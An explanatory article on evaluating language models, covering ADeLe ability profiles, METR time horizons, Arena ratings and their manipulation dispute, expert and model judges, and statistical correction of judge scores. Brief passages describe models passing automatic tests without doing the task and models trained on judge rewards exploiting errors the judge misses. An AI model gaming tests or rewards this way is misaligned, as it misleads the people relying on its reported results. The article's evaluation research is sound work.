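To estimate a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate against the demand level on each scale. For example, they tested Meta's Llama-3.1-405B on all 16,108 items. To estimate its knowledge of natural sciences, they kept the 3,785 items on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, because the model may have failed other items for a different reason. They then fitted a falling logistic curve to the success rates at each level. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, which was 4.3.

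Unlike an average, this score doesn't depend on the mix of items. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 items correctly. Repeating the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. The score doesn't depend on other models either, because ADeLe, unlike item response theory, sets the difficulty of items in advance.

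The scores are less certain at the top of the scale. To constrain the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and they gave this imaginary point half the total weight in the fit. The best models still succeeded on many items at level 5, and their estimated abilities on some scales are above 5. The battery does not distinguish between levels above 5, so those estimates depend heavily on the assumption.

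Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models this way. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The last finding rests on only about 300 items. In both model families they compared by size, the largest model was barely more able than the second largest.

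The profiles also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of a project its researchers worked on, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

### One contract, worked through

Suppose the law firm wants to know whether a model can find the final repayment date in a 60-page loan agreement. Three clauses affect the date, and an amendment near the end changes one of them. An annotator rates the task's demands, and the firm compares those ratings with the model's ability profile. All the numbers here are invented.

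| Scale | Demand of the item | Ability of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 4 | 3.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | 4.4 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 3 | 4.6 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 4.5 |

The other demands are all 2 or lower. Attention has the highest demand, so this item is of the kind that Zhou and colleagues would use to fit the model's attention curve. If that curve has a slope of 1.5, the predicted chance of success is

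P = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5 × (3.2 − 4))) ≈ 23%

The model knows enough law and can follow the clauses, but it will probably overlook the amendment. If a clerk at the firm extracts the repayment clauses and the amendment first, the demand for attention might fall to 2. The highest demands would then be the three at level 3. Of the abilities these involve, the model's lowest is logical reasoning, at 4.2, and with the same slope its chance of success would rise to about 86%.

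The explanation could still be wrong because demands tend to rise together, and two pairs of scales had correlations above 0.8 across the battery. A model that seems to lack attention may instead have trouble with something else that long documents require. The firm can test this by giving the model 30 agreements, both in full and as extracted clauses. If the model performs the same on both versions, attention wasn't the problem.

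### How accurate the forecasts are

Reading one curve uses only an item's highest demand. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor is a random forest that takes an item's 19 numbers and returns a probability of success. It averages the output of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the demand for logical reasoning above 3?"

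They measured how well the predictors distinguish successes from failures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. For example, if a predictor gives 90% and 60% to two summaries that turn out to be good, and 70% and 30% to two that turn out to be bad, there are four ways to pair a good summary with a bad one. The predictor orders three of these pairs correctly and gets one wrong, by putting the 60% below the 70%, so its AUROC is 0.75.

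For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on new items from tasks the predictor had seen in training, 0.85 on items from unseen tasks, and 0.83 on items from unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with two others that work from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other used a small Llama model fine-tuned to forecast success. The table gives the average AUROC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

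| Source of the new items | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels only matched the fine-tuned model, although training a predictor on them took four seconds on a laptop chip instead of 300 hours on a specialised processor. On unfamiliar tasks, they did better. A high demand for logic makes an item harder in most benchmarks, but a predictor that has learned which words go with success in one benchmark can do worse than chance in another, as the 0.480 shows.

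Predicted probabilities also have to match how often the model succeeds, which AUROC doesn't measure. If a predictor halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, but the forecasts would be far too low. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on seen tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 points for the fine-tuned Llama.

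Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, but that number appears to be the AUROC, not the share of forecasts that come true. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, so someone who forecast success on every item would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

Good forecasts don't prove that the 18 scales are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues report in the supplement that a predictor using only six of the 19 numbers did nearly as well, with an AUROC typically 0.01 to 0.03 lower. One that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability also did fairly well, even though none of the three is a cognitive ability or a kind of knowledge. The ADeLe Team accepts that the initial choice of scales matters little, provided researchers check how well the scales predict results.

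### Forecasting without an answer key

Rating an item's demands doesn't require knowing the answer, so the firm can forecast the model's success on all 4,800 unmarked contracts. Suppose the predictor gives 3,000 of them a 90% chance of a good summary and the other 1,800 a 60% chance. The firm should then expect 2,700 + 1,080 = 3,780 good summaries, or about 79%. It could also send the lawyer the contracts with the lowest forecasts first.

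The method still depends on labels, because Zhou and colleagues could train the predictors only on items they had scored. It works without a key on new items to the extent that demands affect success in the same way as they did in the battery. The forecast is also based on the contract alone, so it stays at 90% for a simple lease even if the model invents a clause in its summary.

The lawyer's 200 marks can show whether the forecasts suit this kind of work, but there are reasons to doubt it. The battery consists of text questions that are mostly factual, and few of them require as much writing skill as a contract summary. Predictors also need training items with combinations of demands similar to those of the new task, and Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop in AUROC on unseen benchmarks to gaps in the battery. The drop was largest for reasoning models, with o1's AUROC falling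 from 0.85 on seen tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

A random forest can't extrapolate, so its forecast for an item harder than anything in the battery will resemble its forecasts for the hardest items in its training data. The label "5+" also doesn't distinguish an item at level 5 from one that would be at level 8. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+, but those levels will be of little use until someone collects and scores enough items that hard.

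The annotator can also misjudge a new task. If GPT-4o overrated every item by one level, the forecasts would barely change, because the predictor would have learned from ratings with the same error. Errors that affect only the new task are worse. Suppose an indemnity clause looks routine but contains a trap that the annotator misses, so it rates the demand for legal knowledge at 2 instead of 4. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1.5, the forecast chance of success would be 95% when the true chance is 50%. These mistakes are most likely on work that the annotator couldn't do itself, which is also where answer keys are scarce. A better annotator would help, but the firm would have to re-rate the old items to keep the scales comparable.

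A rubric based on human difficulty would give low demand levels to items that are hard only for machines, such as counting the letters in a word. Ratings also don't capture the effect of wording, because two versions of a question get the same demand levels even if a model answers only one of them correctly.

The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and a predictor fitted to one model isn't valid for its successor, so each new model has to be tested on the battery. The battery becomes less informative as models improve. o1 already answered 84% of the items correctly, so today's best models probably fail on few of them, and they may also have trained on the items, which are public. Testing them is at least fairly cheap. Zhou and colleagues report in the supplement that 6,179 of the items give nearly the same profiles as the full set, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the same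 kind of rating to select small subsets of other benchmarks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced since the first version and has asked other researchers to help build a new one.

### Time as the only demand

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by a single demand, the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, and the model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

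METR mostly uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need less. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the fit uses the logarithm of the human time, so it can be written as

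P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time t doubles. This is the formula from item response theory, with log₂ t as the difficulty. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 86% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

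### One scale or many

The ADeLe Team points out that METR's scale is close to ADeLe's volume dimension, and argues that one dimension can explain and predict much less than 18. The team is defending its own method, but METR's results support the point. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, it should have had roughly even odds on every one of these tasks.

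Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The study also shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. In October 2026, the agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon below four hours, whereas METR's figure a month later was 27 hours.

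Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR had acknowledged. For example, the tasks involve no other people or agents to coordinate with, and most mistakes have minor consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. So a 27-hour horizon is good evidence about well-specified software tasks, but the law firm can't conclude from it that a model will manage a contract review that takes a lawyer one hour.

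The case for a single scale is strongest when the question is how fast AI is improving. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks saturate so quickly that no ordinary test could measure both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write complex programs. Time covers the whole range, from tasks of one second to tasks of many hours. METR can measure it with a clock, while ADeLe's levels depend on a model's reading of a rubric. Hours are also easier to understand than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the index, though, the time horizon can't show how fast ability itself is growing, because the answer depends on the choice of scale.

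### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Kinniment and colleagues add in their full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One cause is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. If a model passes nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, and by May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours on that set was unreliable.

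Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to time. At $150 an hour, three professionals who each spend 40 hours on one task cost $18,000, and METR can use only the attempts that succeed. People are also becoming a less useful standard. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Scoring is also harder than it seems, because models sometimes pass an automatic test without doing the task. METR searches for such cases with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

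Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't suit many long projects because their results vary in quality. METR has therefore tried measuring a model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and above each model's horizon, people achieved more for the same money.

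That contest judges each entry by its time, but most long projects have no such measure. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

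## Scoring open-ended answers with human and model judges

No simple measurement can score a legal memo. Suppose a law firm's client wants to leave a supply contract because a port has closed, and two models each write ten pages of advice. There is no reference answer, and two good memos could recommend different things. The firm needs a judge, a person or model that scores another model's output, and it has to decide how the judge should assess the memos.

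### Who judges, and how

Ordinary users are the cheapest human judges and can score answers to their own questions, but most can't check a point of law. Experts who can are slow and expensive. A model can read two legal memos in seconds and, if it has tools, look up the cases they cite.

Judges commonly work in one of three ways.

- They compare two memos and pick the better one. This is easy to do, but both memos may be bad.
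- They grade each memo, for example from 1 to 5. This gives an absolute level, but one judge's 3 may be another's 4.
- They tick off a rubric, a list of requirements that an expert wrote in advance. The firm's rubric might give 3 points for quoting the clause on events beyond the parties' control, 3 for the notice deadline and 2 for suggesting another port, and take away 4 for an invented case. A memo with the clause, the deadline and an invented case scores 2 out of 8.

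A rubric shows what went wrong, but it gives no credit for a good argument that its author didn't anticipate.

### Ratings from pairwise votes

The best-known comparison test is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons.

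Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a user prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. If B also leads model C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no user has compared the two. The formula is the one from item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty, and a computer fits it to the votes in the same way.

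A single rating per model can summarize users' preferences only if those preferences are consistent. If users preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pair was compared mostly on a different kind of request, no set of ratings could reproduce all three results.

The leading models now have very similar ratings. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the top two text models in early September at 1507 and 1505, with the top ten within about 15 points. The rating formula predicts that users would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 52% of the time. It would take more than 100,000 direct votes between the top two models to distinguish their 2-point gap from zero.

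A vote shows which answer a user liked. For a birthday poem, that may be enough. But someone who asks a factual question often doesn't know the answer, and may vote for a response that is clear, confident and wrong. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if the votes had been random. In one case, the winning answer had invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in this criticism, and some of the disagreement may be over taste.

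Arena also offers ratings that control for style. For instance, if longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the calculation can attribute the extra wins to length instead of the model. This removes some of the reward for padding, but it treats true and false sentences of the same length alike.

### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score will tend to get an inflated rating, because the highest score is partly luck. In symbols, if R̂ₖ is the measured rating of variant k and all the variants are equally good,

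E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N)] > E[R̂ₖ]

To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small vision model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between them.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulations put it at about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20, figures that are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible for luck alone, since the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would on average score about 14 points too high. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the gap between the two identical copies was within the margin of error, but a developer could still have published the higher score.

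New votes remove the luck, but the developer keeps the advantage of having chosen the one voters like best from 27 real candidates. Two variants of a larger vision model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that luck alone would rarely produce. Arena considers such selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but which models are best depends on what they are for. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced. Willison also complained that Arena's first reply ignored the main point, that developers could quietly withdraw low scores.

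Developers also receive data from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 30%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a small model's training raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the result is not direct evidence about Arena ratings, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model. The gain still looks like the effect of training on the test task.

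Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules. Developers may still test several variants privately, but Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it publishes a list of retired models. These changes address luck and some of the secrecy. Singh and colleagues had recommended requiring developers to publish the scores of rejected variants, but the rules don't include this. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Constantin reports that Arena now has annualized revenue of $100 million from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

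### Experts comparing finished work

The law firm would trust lawyers' votes more. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the private test of professional work mentioned earlier, uses experts as judges in pairwise comparisons. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. Other experts then reviewed each task an average of five times.

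For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional and chose the better one. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional won, and defined agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two experts' verdicts. Agreement was 71%, compared with the 56% expected if experts chose among the three verdicts at random. If we ignore ties and assume that one verdict is correct and that experts err independently, each expert is right about 82% of the time and a majority vote of three is right about 92% of the time.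 But some of the disagreement is surely over taste, and in those cases adding experts only gives a better estimate of the average taste.

Presentation strongly affected the experts' judgments. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its documents for formatting faults and avoid wordiness, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The comparison was also not entirely blind, because experts could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

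GDPval's tasks also state everything the model needs to know, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left out some of the context. The research firm SemiAnalysis made GDPval's reliance on fully specified tasks its main criticism when it released a rival test, GDPx, in November 2026. One GDPx task requires the model to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files on a company takeover. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. OpenAI has moved to longer assignments in an internal GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The GDPx result is probably the better guide for a firm whose lawyers would give the model a folder of old emails to search.

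### Rubrics

An expert can write a rubric once, and other people or models can then use it to score any number of answers, whereas expert comparisons have to be repeated for each new model. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics for scoring the replies. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. HealthBench is still in use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on it.

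A harder version for clinical work, HealthBench Professional, also scores answers written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a product OpenAI built for clinicians. Doctors had written about a third of the examples to expose models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. However, rubrics tend to reward complete answers, so physicians may lose points for leaving out what a patient doesn't need to hear.

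OpenAI has run a comparison without a fixed rubric, which could help to settle this. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those of other physicians on accuracy, communication and completeness, across 3,500 responses. The two results support each other, but OpenAI ran both tests on its own models.

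*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of business decisions from the company Sovrano AI, used all three formats on the same answers. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about European business problems, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. For each question, two experts graded six models' answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning, marked them against the checklist and ranked them. The work took more than 4,000 hours.

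Agreement between the two experts was modest in every format. For the rankings, it averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, so they put about 67% of pairs of answers in the same order. Agreement was about the same for the grades, at 0.35, and higher for the checklists, at 0.43, or about 72% of pairs. Specific requirements seem to reduce the influence of taste without eliminating it.

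Arnal and colleagues counted a question as solved if the answer had an average grade of at least 3 and met at least 60% of its checklist. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9%, while experts' own answers to 33 of the questions reached 92.4%. This gap overstates the experts' advantage, because the people who wrote the answers also wrote the checklists and had rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until a small model could meet no more than 60% of the requirements. The rankings are better evidence. Experts who didn't know which answer was human put it first 74% of the time.

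### Models as judges

EuroExec takes about five hours of an expert's time for each question, so few evaluators could repeat it for every new model. Many use a model as the judge instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to study this practice systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They also measured three biases.

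One bias in model judges was a preference for the answer shown first. Each judge compared two similar answers, then compared them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model did so in only 24%. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

Some judges also favoured longer answers. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating each list in different words, two of the three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the data were too limited to establish that the models favoured their own answers.

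Those judges are long obsolete, so their figures show which biases to test for but not how large they are today. The law firm can measure position and length bias in its own judge by swapping the order of 200 pairs of memos and padding a sample of them. Favouritism is harder to isolate. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 that agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. Its agreement with experts was lower on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which is consistent with a bias towards its own kind of output. But experts also agreed less with one another about the work of stronger models, so part of the drop may only mean that good work is harder to tell apart.

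Arnal and colleagues found a different error when they had DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was not among the six competitors, repeat the experts' work. The table gives the average grade out of 5 and the share of checklist requirements met.

| Model | Grade, experts | Grade, model judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
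| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, but exaggerated the differences between them. Its grades were higher than the experts' for the three best models and lower for the others. On the checklists, it scored every model lower than the experts did, by 1 point for the best model and nearly 11 for the worst. A firm could have used this judge to choose which model to buy, but to estimate how many requirements a typical memo will miss, it would at least have to correct the judge's scores against some expert marks.

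The judge's rankings also agreed better with each expert's (0.47) than the experts' rankings agreed with each other's (0.34). Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the exaggerated differences, but that can't be the whole explanation, because this measure depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. More likely, the model applies much the same standard every time, while each expert has individual quirks. This consistency is useful, but any mistake in the standard affects every answer. The study tested only one model as a judge, so others may err differently.

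### What a judge gains from evidence

Judges can't detect some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model had three passages to work from and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found no error in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range.

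Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested this on seven public datasets by changing only what the judge could see. On one set of claims that people had already checked against sources, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of sound claims left alone. Guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored between 57% and 59% without the source and between 78% and 80% with it. Even the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

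Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, the judge found 98% of the errors that it found with the full source. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article cancelled most of the benefit of showing the article, perhaps because the judge marked down acceptable summaries that differed from the reference. The law firm should therefore show the judge the contract, but be cautious about adding a reference memo.

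Criticism from a badly informed judge can also make a model's answers worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers in response to a judge's criticism, and a program checked whether they met the user's requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the judge couldn't see the task. It rose to 87% when the model was told to revise but given no criticism.

The judge often has to find the evidence itself because nobody has it ready. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), covers judges that run code, open files and search the web before they decide. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a program, such a judge can run the program. If a medical report recommends a dose, the judge can look up the current prescribing information. For the law firm, it could search for each case cited in a memo and check that the case exists and supports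 the point.

Tools help a judge most when a specific observation would settle the question. The survey compared five judges with tools on three sets of human preferences and found uneven gains. This is unsurprising, since a web search can't show which of two memos reads better. A judge can also lack the right tool. OpenAI's automatic GDPval grader has no internet access and can run only one programming language, so OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks.

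### Errors that look right

Even a judge that can answer a question correctly may accept a wrong answer to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. One of these questions was an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. When given a reference solution, it failed in only 3 trials. Today's judges are far better at mathematics, but so are the models they judge, and the hardest work has no reference solution.

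The problem is worse when the judge knows less than the model it is judging. Suppose an older model gets 20 of every 100 memos wrong, and the judge catches 16 of them. A newer model gets 25 wrong, but only a specialist would notice its mistakes, and the judge catches 5. If the judge passes every sound memo, the older model scores 84% and the newer one 95%, although the newer one is worse. Scoring more memos would only make the firm more confident in the wrong ranking, and a second judge would help only if it caught different errors. The judge can also reject a sound argument because it is unfamiliar.

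Training can make this worse. Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards to train models, as You and colleagues note. A model trained this way gains as much from a mistake the judge misses as from a correct answer.

Tools narrow the gap when the missing knowledge is recorded somewhere, but they can't settle a point of law that no court has decided. Human experts have the same gap wherever models have overtaken them. The physicians' scores on HealthBench Professional suggest this may already be happening in medicine. The firm can use the senior lawyer's 200 marks to see how often its model judge passes a bad memo, but only if the lawyer can recognize a bad one.

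## Correcting a judge with a small set of trusted labels

The senior lawyer's 200 marks are too few to give a precise score on their own, but the firm can use them to estimate how far off its model judge is and correct the judge's score on everything else.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose the firm has 10,200 contract summaries from one model. The judge grades all of them, and the lawyer grades 200 chosen at random. The judge passes 78% of the 10,000 summaries the lawyer doesn't see. Of the other 200, the judge passes 80% and the lawyer passes 74%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected score is 78 − 6 = 72%.

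Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For averages it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Let f(x) be the judge's verdict on output x and y the lawyer's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the judge alone grades N outputs and both grade another n, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

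Over repeated samples, the first term averages to the judge's pass rate, E[f], and the second to the judge's bias, E[f] − E[y]. Subtracting the second from the first leaves E[y], the true pass rate, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is.

This reasoning requires both sets of outputs to come from the same source, so the lawyer can't pick out the interesting ones. The firm also can't use the 200 marks to improve the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even rewording the judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements makes its error seem smaller than it is. The method also treats the lawyer's marks as correct, so if 3% of all summaries contain a mistake that the lawyer overlooks, the corrected score will be about 3 points too high.

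The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_f₋ᵧ/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_f₋ᵧ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts and σ²_f is the variance of the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge passed 22 summaries that the lawyer failed, and failed 10 that the lawyer passed. The interval is then 5.5 points either way, compared with 6.1 for the lawyer's marks alone. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's bias with only 200 marks, so a million more verdicts from the judge would hardly help.

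With a poor judge, the bias can be harder to estimate than the score itself, and subtracting it makes the result less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Here ȳ is the lawyer's pass rate, and f̄_N and f̄ₙ are the judge's pass rates on the large and small sets. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives 74 + 0.6 × (78 − 80) = 72.8%, plus or minus 5.1 points. With the best weight, adding the judge never makes the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone.

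### Why high agreement is not enough

The judge in this example agrees with the lawyer on 168 of the 200 summaries, or 84%. Even a judge with a high agreement rate can need correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such a judge can put models in the wrong order.

Suppose a judge supplies the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. Model A correctly answers the same 80 plus 5 others, and model B correctly answers those 80 plus 15 others, so their true scores are 85% and 95%. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the key marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so A scores 95% against it and B scores 85%. The key would also reverse the ranking of any other group of models that all correctly answer every question the judge gets right.

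Real models' errors don't line up so neatly. With more than two options, a model and a judge can also both be wrong but choose different answers. To see how much of the effect remains, Dorner and colleagues used models' answers as the key for MMLU, which has four options per question. In one test, GPT-4 (84% accurate) graded Claude Sonnet and several fictitious models, made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B (79% accurate) graded the ten best models on the HELM leaderboard. Both keys badly scrambled the rankings, although the second did not fully reverse the order.

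Dorner and colleagues also calculate how much bias a given agreement rate allows. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee their order. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and ranking them with the same guarantee would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

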